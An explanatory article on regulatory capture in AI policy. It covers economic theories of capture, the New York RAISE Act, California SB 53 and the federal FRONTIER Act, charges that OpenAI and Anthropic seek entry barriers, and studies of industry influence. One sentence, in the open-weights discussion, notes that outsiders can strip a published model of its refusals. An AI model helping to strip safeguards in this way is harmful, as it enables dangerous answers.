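# Regulatory capture and elite influence over AI safety standards and licensing

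## What regulatory capture means and which AI rules are in dispute

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists first developed the idea for industries such as trucking and electricity. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it concerns the few companies that train the most capable models, and the laws, safety standards and audits that would govern them. Many leaders of these companies have said that governments should help supervise the technology, and industry leaders are among those now urging the US Congress to step in, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Critics call such requests an attempt at capture. It is unclear how much oversight these leaders would accept.

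The charge of regulatory capture in AI is a few years old and comes from people with interests of their own. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) list the investor Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, among those who made the charge in 2023. They question the sincerity of such accusations when they serve the accuser's business. Senator Elizabeth Warren made nearly the opposite complaint in December 2026, when AP reported her saying that many technology chiefs want no meaningful federal rules at all. Both complaints are called capture, but they concern different rules and require different evidence.

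### Where each kind of rule applies to a model

Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and can enforce. A technical standard is a written specification of how to test or build a system. Companies may ignore it unless a law or contract requires it or accepts it as proof of compliance. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation checks a developer's claims about safety. A licence is official permission that a company needs to train, use or release a model. Unlike an auditor, who can only report a failing, a licensing authority can keep a model off the market.

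Suppose a company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model would exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then a further 2 × 10²⁵ would qualify too. Most of the Act's duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

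At the planning stage, a licensing law would make the company wait for permission. New York's law comes close to this. A large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the developer, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons. The regulator can require more information, but the Act's own list includes no safety test to pass, so the filing works more like a registration than a licence.

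Technical standards become relevant when the company tests the model. New York requires it to publish a safety framework that describes how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry consensus best practices", how it decides that a capability is dangerous, and how it uses third parties to assess the risk. The Act itself does not set a test for whether, say, a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, so whoever writes the standards has a large influence on what the duty requires in practice. By the time it releases the model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

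New York does not oblige the company to undergo an audit. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties:

- Every developer above 10²⁶ operations publishes a transparency report for each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
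- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending also publishes a safety framework and undergoes an annual compliance audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending also retains an "independent verification organization", which judges on a continuing basis whether the company keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

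The bill does contain a licence, but the verification organisations need it, not the models.

After release, the company in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and for a renewable 90 days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike with a licence, the developer may go ahead until an official stops it, and the official must justify the order at a hearing.

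### Definitions of capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and uses it above all to control the entry of new firms. Read strictly, this is a prediction about regulation in general, and it leaves little room to ask whether a particular rule serves the public.

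Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) defines capture broadly as any process through which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Neither sense fits AI well. The broad one would count almost every law that anyone lobbied for as capture, and the narrow one would exclude most of AI policy, where several developers compete and the agencies are new or do not yet exist.

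In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use the term only when regulation repeatedly shifts away from the public interest and toward the industry's, in law or in application, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Wei and colleagues, adapting work by Carpenter, Dal Bó and others, define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Industry may influence policymakers directly, through lobbying, donations, job prospects or control of the information they rely on, or indirectly, through universities, think tanks or the press.

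This definition covers rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too weak. In entry-barrier capture, the case Stigler had in mind, established firms obtain rules that raise competitors' costs or keep them out. In what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, the industry weakens the rules or their enforcement. A compute threshold could serve either purpose, because a low one might load paperwork onto small rivals and a high one might let large developers escape the rules. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to raise the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

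Capture can also happen after a statute is passed, when officials amend its requirements or enforce them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by rule, so a developer that failed to get a higher threshold from Congress could try again with one official. In New York, only the attorney general can sue under the RAISE Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the industry captured the attorney general's office, the Act could have very little effect even if its wording never changed.

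### Carpenter's standard of proof

In the 2013 volume's chapter on detecting capture, Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture must establish three things. First, they must state the public interest specifically enough for evidence to count against their statement. Second, they must show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Third, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

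The first step, defining the public interest, is already hard in AI policy. Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and found 14 distinct goals in the answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the experts were divided over goals such as innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts preventing disasters first can disagree about whether the same licensing law departs from the public interest at all. Carpenter's standard does not settle that disagreement, but it requires anyone who alleges capture to state which goal the allegation rests on.

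In a hypothetical case of entry-barrier capture, a state legislature wants outside audits of frontier models. Its expert panel advises it to admit any auditor with proven skill in security testing, since more auditors would mean quicker checks of the same quality. The state's largest developer then sends the committee chair an amendment that admits only auditors with five years' experience of frontier models. Only one firm qualifies, and the developer has already booked it for two years. The committee adopts the amendment unchanged, and rivals cannot release their models because they cannot find an auditor. In emails disclosed in a later lawsuit, the developer's executives plan this delay and the chair admits to having no other source for the five-year figure. The case counts as capture because the panel's advice is evidence of what serves the public interest, the amendment departs from that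 advice, and the emails link the departure to the developer.

In a neighbouring state, a developer lobbies hard for a law on incident reporting, its staff testify, and the governor thanks it at the signing. The law gives it an advantage because it already files such reports, while a smaller rival has to hire people to do so. But the text matches what university researchers had proposed a year earlier, and the rival's extra cost is small compared with the harm that early warnings prevent. The developer's influence and benefit are clear, but policy has not moved away from the public interest, so the claim of capture fails. Suppose instead that legislators had cut the penalties to almost nothing in a last-minute bargain among themselves that no company asked for. The public would have lost, but the claim would still fail because the industry did not cause the loss.

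Under New York's law, the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Trahan's office published it, has no such condition. Someone who thinks the public needs warning of every theft can fairly call New York's wording a departure from the public interest. To call it capture, they would have to show that developers sought the condition and that legislators adopted it for that reason. New York's legislature also wrote into the law that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice. Making that practice a duty will cost them less than it costs a newcomer, but this does not prove capture unless someone shows that the public interest required more than the existing practice.

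Evidence on causes is scarce because most information about industry influence is not public. Wei and colleagues therefore relied on anonymous interviews. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy amounted to capture, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before California, New York or Illinois had a frontier AI law.

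### The rules in December 2026

California acted first with SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Its duties began on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Like New York's RAISE Act, it has a higher tier for developers with revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Trahan's office describes Illinois SB 315 as a closely related statute.

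The FRONTIER Act could override parts of all three, and its sponsors may no longer agree on how far. The July 2026 version contained ceiling preemption, which would bar states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, audits or incident reporting for frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan released a summary on 19 November that switches to floor preemption, under which more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

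Two California bills from 2025 focus on AI auditors and certifiers more than on developers. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duty | Status |
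|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; stricter tier presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and copyright policy; stricter tier adds risk assessment and incident reports | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
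| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines as California | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure filing | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Frontier-safety duties related to California's and New York's | State statute; start date unconfirmed |
| California SB 813 | Developers that seek certification; private certifiers | Certification by designated private bodies | Introduced 2025; final outcome unconfirmed |
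| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state, rules of conduct | Introduced 2025; final outcome unconfirmed |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose chiefs signed | Internal and external auditors assess safety | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Transparency and incident reports; audits for the larger tiers | House bill, not enacted; under revision |

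## The view that large AI firms want rules that keep rivals out

Many critics believe that the largest AI companies ask for regulation because it would hurt their competitors more than it would hurt them. A company with billions in revenue can pay for licences, audits and lawyers, but a start-up may not be able to, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to copy may have no practical way to comply. The reasoning behind this charge, called entry-barrier capture, comes from economists who studied oil, trucking and airlines.

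### Stigler on who obtains regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler listed four ways a government can help an industry. It can pay subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products or help to fix prices. Subsidies attract new firms, which then take a share of the money. American oil refiners preferred import quotas for this reason, since they would have had to share cash with every new refinery. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler proposed as a general hypothesis that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since 1938.

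Stigler thought that voters would reject the oil quota if they voted on it directly and knew what it did. But they vote rarely, and for representatives who decide hundreds of questions at once. The quota cost each American roughly $25 a year, too little to justify the effort of studying it, while a refiner with millions at stake would study it closely. A few firms can also organise more easily than millions of consumers, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Stigler also suggested, only as a plausible conjecture, that a concentrated industry can put more money into a campaign for legislation.

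Politicians grant the rule because they need what the industry can give them. Stigler wrote that an industry must give a party "votes and resources" in return, which include campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. If a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone else. The people who would have paid for those favours seldom form a bloc that could protect the representative.

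Stigler tested the theory on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railway journeys were long, which made trucks less of a threat. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and law, gave weaker results, which he admitted were not robust. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article, because he asserted that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule".

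The AI industry fits part of this account well. A handful of companies have a great deal at stake, and most people who use their products will never read a bill on frontier models. But the likely losers from an entry barrier include Meta and some of the richest venture capital firms in the United States, which can also organise. Stigler allowed for this kind of opposition. He expected an occupation to struggle to get a licensing law if it had few customers, because they could easily combine against it.

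### Peltzman's regulator

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and found that no single interest should win everything. In the version applied to prices, the regulator chooses a price p to maximize its political majority, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. M falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because firms give political support in return. Profit depends on the price, rising from no excess profit at the competitive price to a peak at the monopoly price.

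The regulator does best at the price where one more dollar would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from the industry:

−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

The left side is the support that consumers withdraw when the price rises by a dollar. The right side is the support gained per dollar of profit, multiplied by the extra profit from that increase. At the monopoly price the profit curve is flat, so a small cut barely reduces profits but is still noticeable to consumers, and the regulator gains support by making it. At the competitive price firms earn no profits, so a small increase creates some and gains more support from firms than it loses from consumers. The regulator therefore chooses a price between the two. It would choose the monopoly price only if consumers offered no resistance to the last increase, and the competitive price only if firms offered no support in return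 for higher profits.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make and buyers take 30 − p units at price p. Profit is (p − 10)(30 − p), which peaks at $100 when the price is $20. If a $1 price increase loses the regulator as much support as $6 of industry profit gains, the regulator's best price is $17. Cutting the price from $18 to $17 lowers profit by $5, which is less than $6 and so worth it to the regulator, but cutting it further to $16 would lower profit by another $7.

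In Peltzman's model, incumbents should expect less from a government than from a perfectly run private cartel. The model's implications for how much regulation AI will attract are less clear, because AI is growing fast but has few leading firms. Peltzman thought that fast-growing industries attract regulation because politicians have more to share out. He also thought that politicians gain less by regulating an industry with a few competing firms than by regulating a monopoly or a crowded market, because prices in such an industry already lie between the monopoly and competitive levels.

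### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler and Peltzman explain why a government might protect an industry, but they say less about why a company would ask for a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. A firm that tries to ruin rivals by selling below cost loses money first and may never recover it, whereas a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing. The leader gains even if its rivals stay in business, because they produce less and the price goes up.

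Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, and the dominant firm gains when the price rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose each extra dollar of price makes buyers take 100 fewer units, and each extra dollar of margin makes the small firms offer 100 more. A new standard adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by 50 cents. Buyers then take 50 fewer units, and the small firms, whose margin has shrunk by 50 cents, offer 50 fewer. The dominant firm gains if the standard adds less than 50 cents to its average cost.

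Many of the costs in AI regulation are fixed, which means they do not depend on how many customers a company has. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs like those in the example above. A fixed cost does not make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it may not change a rival's prices, but if it is large enough the rival will leave the market or never enter.

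A fixed compliance cost can take a much larger share of revenue from a small firm than from a large one. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to keep a safety team, commission audits and file reports, at a cost of $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size. A firm with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance. An entrant with $100 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent, a share 200 times as large and possibly more than its whole profit. The comparison probably exaggerates the entrant's difficulty, because a young AI company may have raised billions from investors and may already spend far more than $20 million on computing.

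Suppose that legislators exempt every firm with revenue below $500 million, the threshold that California and New York use for their stricter duties. New firms then pay nothing, so the law no longer stops them from starting, but growing firms face a barrier at the threshold. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million owes $20 million, or about 4 per cent of its revenue. If it earns a profit of 10 per cent before compliance costs, its profit drops from about $50 million to about $30 million and doesn't return to $50 million until its revenue reaches $700 million. Until then, it would have been better off staying below the threshold. Some firms may therefore delay growth or sell themselves to a larger company.

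### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule can keep rivals out even if most of its supporters have never thought about market share. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and did more business when the law closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the same law for moral reasons.

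The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers give them money. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that the Baptists also monitor enforcement, which saves the bootleggers the trouble. He advised readers to look at the details of a rule, where the two groups' interests differ. Baptists might have welcomed a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not have, because they wanted fewer competitors and just as many drinkers.

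Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean the exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups were pleased. The rule also pleased interests tied to high-sulphur coal from the eastern states, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. A limit on emissions would have let each plant choose how to comply. Yandle treats rules that prescribe a technology, or that are stricter for new plants than for old ones, as signs that bootleggers influenced them.

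In AI policy, a researcher who fears a catastrophe can support the same licensing bill as a company worried about competition. The researcher's sincerity isn't evidence of the company's motives, and the fact that a company would profit from the bill doesn't prove that the bill is bad.

### The charge against OpenAI and Anthropic

The accusation became prominent after a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked what should be done, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The agency would also be able to take a licence away. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Altman wanted companies to test models before release and publish the results, and suggested a mix of licensing and registration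 for models above a threshold.

Senators liked Altman's testimony. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called him "night and day compared to other CEOs", but the article argued that the licensing plan was not ready. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) was more suspicious, arguing that technology executives had learned not to fight regulation openly and now promoted the kind they preferred.

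Marc Andreessen made the economic argument explicit a few weeks later in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Borrowing Yandle's terms, he described people who fear AI for moral reasons as the Baptists. He said the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying to capture regulation of the industry. He feared that a few companies would control AI if their warnings led governments to restrict open models.

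In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue a strategy of regulatory capture and blamed it for a wave of state legislation that he said was hurting start-ups. He had left that post by September 2026, when he returned to the subject after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on leading developers to slow down together under outside supervision. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," Sacks wrote in a post quoted in a Townhall column by Erick Erickson. He also disputed the independence of METR, an evaluator that Amodei had named. Sacks added that if the companies insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, that would confirm "just another bid for regulatory capture".

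Erickson argues in his column that audits are a fixed cost, which Anthropic can absorb and a start-up cannot, while legal liability grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic more. He finds it telling that Amodei calls for audits in his essay but does not mention liability. He also thinks federal approval based on model size would hurt Meta, because Anthropic and OpenAI can neither buy nor outspend its open models. The column is best read only as a statement of this position, since Erickson says Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it at his request.

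The argument about open-weight models is the strongest part of the case. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, correct a fault or switch it off, but a company that has published the weights can do none of this to the copies that other people hold. If a licensing agency required these controls for every model above a certain size, closed developers could comply at little extra cost, while open-weight developers could not comply however much they spent. This resembles the mandatory standard in Salop and Scheffman's account, which excludes a rival and costs the leader very little.

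Closed companies also have most reason to fear competition from open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that the best open-weight models were little more than four months behind the leading closed American models. Many are Chinese, and they cost less to use. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in October 2026, suggests that open-weight models may be the real target of the proposed rules, although Amodei's essay does not mention them. The article adds a financial motive, which is that if all the leading companies slow down, each can spend less on training without being overtaken. That saving would last only if open-weight developers slowed down too, so a company with this motive would want rules that bind them.

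Two experts with less at stake commercially take a middle position. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the call for a slowdown was "very suspicious", but she believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also thinks many of the fears are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". There is also a safety case against open weights that does not depend on the closed companies' claims. Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics, pointed out in the Tom's Hardware article that outsiders can strip a published model of its refusals to answer dangerous questions.

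The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes the charge more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, because a few organised companies get the benefits while everyone else bears a small part of the cost. He would leave most AI harms to the courts and to general law on matters such as fraud and injury. His argument applies Stigler's reasoning to a new industry, but it does not show that any particular AI law resulted from capture.

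Most of the prominent accusers have commercial interests of their own. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. When LeCun made his accusation, he worked for Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, which also invests in start-ups. Lighter regulation could raise the value of assets that each man or his employer owned. By Yandle's logic, these interests do not make the accusers wrong, but a reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic might profit from them should discount these accusations equally.

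Altman's position also changed. At his next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that poorly designed rules should not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who believes that OpenAI wanted a licensing agency in 2023 to keep rivals out has to explain why its interest fell when it had more rivals.

### Rules that bind only the largest developers

The theory has the most difficulty explaining the rules that legislators have actually written. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. California and New York apply their stricter duties only to developers with high revenue, and the federal FRONTIER Act would do the same. Such a rule works like a tax on incumbents. In the illustrative case above, the firm with $20 billion in revenue pays $20 million and the entrant pays nothing.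 Salop and Scheffman's condition then fails because the rule does not raise the entrant's costs, so the leader gets no higher price to offset its own costs.

Stigler and Peltzman could both explain an exemption for start-ups as a concession made to get a bill passed. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that governments tend to favour them when handing out benefits. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent. In Peltzman's model, a regulator can also tax some producers while helping the rest. But if the exemption for start-ups is wide enough, large developers bear the costs of regulation without the protection from rivals that was supposed to be their reason for wanting it.

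A narrower version of the charge may still hold. A threshold set only in computing power would cover more newcomers as computing gets cheaper. Duties that apply to all the largest developers can also burden some more than others, especially those that publish their models' weights. If the Secretary of Commerce used the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a model's deployment, a closed developer could shut down its service, but an open-weight developer could not recall copies already downloaded. Critics who allege entry-barrier capture therefore have to say which competitors these laws keep out, and large publishers of open-weight models are a more plausible answer than the start-ups critics usually mention.

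## The view that large AI firms want weak rules or none

The stricter duties in California and New York fall only on the largest developers, so those developers have a reason to want them weakened. Many critics think the companies use their influence mostly to weaken regulation, which would be corrosive capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge that corrosive capture is probably now much more common than attempts to expand regulation. Newer rules on health, safety and the environment cover many industries at once, and companies more often fight such rules than try to use them against competitors. The judge Richard Posner agrees that this change has happened but thinks it makes the word "capture" obsolete, because a firm that wants lower compliance costs is not trying to take over its regulator. Moss and Carpenter still use the word for efforts to weaken regulation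 as well as efforts to expand it.

### How weak rules pay

A company can gain from the delay of a rule even if the rule later takes effect unchanged. If a safety law would cost a developer $20 million a year, as in the earlier illustration, a two-year delay saves it $40 million. A rule that can hold up a release may cost far more. If a new model would add a tenth to the sales of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, each month its release is delayed costs the company about $170 million in sales.

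Companies can also try to narrow whom a rule covers, for example by shifting duties from developers to the businesses that build products on their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a formal model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets a weak minimum safety standard that binds only the specialist, the final product can be less safe than with no standard. One possible reason is that the developer leaves the safety work to the specialist, who is now legally obliged to do it. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialist can improve safety and performance together.

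Voluntary commitments, or a regulator that does very little, can reduce public pressure for stronger rules. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission enforcing the act satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out in their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

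Weak enforcement can make a strict law cheap to break. Suppose a company must spend $20 million to comply with a law or risk a $100 million fine. If the regulator catches half of all violators, breaking the law costs $50 million on average, and a company that cares only about money will comply. If budget cuts reduce the chance of being caught to one in ten, the average cost falls to $10 million and the same company will ignore the law.

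A company that wants to shut out rivals would therefore want a compute threshold low enough to cover them, strict enforcement against them, and a law instead of voluntary commitments, which rivals could ignore. A company that wants to escape regulation would want a high threshold, a late start, a regulator with few staff, and voluntary commitments instead of a law. One company might want both, such as strict rules for open-weight models and loose rules for models on its own servers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

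The remedies differ too. Repealing a rule that keeps rivals out would work against the firms that obtained it, but if industry has weakened a rule, repealing it may give industry what it wanted. Moss and Carpenter suggest that when corrosive capture is severe, governments may need to replace the regulator with a more effective one.

### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Wei and colleagues also asked their interviewees which outcomes they feared and how companies were pursuing them. They found these experts through employers, published lists, web searches and referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and ideologies. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Of the 17 interviews, two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups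 and a foundation, four of them in Europe.

Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, although most did not think it had already happened in the United States. One feared exemptions for particular companies, and another feared that governments would settle for self-regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One thought developers did not yet need regulatory barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

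Each interviewee saw a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews | An example that interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
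| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's pledge to fund like-minded candidates |

Procedural obstruction, such as delaying a standards body's work, came up in one interview, as did flooding officials with more information than they can assess. The counts show how widely a small group of experts shared a concern, but they do not measure how much any channel changed policy. The sample was not random, so it may not represent the field.

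Since the interviews, California, New York and Illinois have adopted frontier AI laws, so companies that wanted no regulation at all have not got their way in those states. The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a total reversal in the federal stance and a growing reluctance to regulate in the European Union. Political spending has also grown. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have backed a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. One reason for discounting entry barriers no longer holds, because the leading developers now earn billions.

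Rules may also weaken for reasons other than industry pressure. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that many policymakers have given up safeguards because they fear another country will win the race to develop AI. If they would have done so without lobbying, the result may be bad policy, but it is not capture. The two explanations are hard to separate because Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies regularly use the same fear to argue against regulation.

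### Capture patterns in news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from their group's collection of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers read each article and marked which of 27 patterns it contained, such as lobbying, private meetings and retaliation against whistleblowers. They recorded 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

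The two most common groups of patterns were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, and what Birhane and colleagues call "elusion of law". The second includes breaking existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, or interpreting them in disputed ways. The most common argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

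The study shows that journalists often report conduct that could weaken regulation. It can't show that the conduct succeeded, because the researchers did not compare the patterns with what governments later did. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, Birhane and colleagues say they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though they think the attempts hint at that loss.

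The counts also don't reliably show which tactics matter most. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the group's own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. It is probably more common than the Reuters figure suggests, since advocacy came up in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. It probably happens in private and seldom makes the news. The average number of patterns per article rose from about two around the earlier events to about three around the French summit in early 2025, but this could reflect a change in reporting as easily as a change in companies' behaviour.

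The results also depended heavily on the readers' judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same patterns in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They then worked through their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Some labels, such as "playing victim" and "hyping technologies", still require a reader to decide whether a company's complaint or claim was justified.

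### The comparison with tobacco, drug and oil companies

Birhane and colleagues argue that AI companies use many of the same tactics as tobacco, drug and oil companies. In the research they draw on, tobacco companies manipulated information, made threats, used preemption and promoted alternatives to policies they disliked. Drug companies cultivated the agencies that approve medicines and funded think tanks and patient groups, while fossil fuel companies sponsored universities and sat on academic boards. The AI industry similarly funds research, campaigns for federal preemption of state laws, and makes voluntary commitments that could replace legal duties.

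The resemblance is a reason to look closely at what AI companies do, but it is weak evidence of capture. Many industries lobby and fund research, including some whose products do little harm. An important difference is that tobacco companies spent decades publicly disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas several leaders of AI companies warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe.

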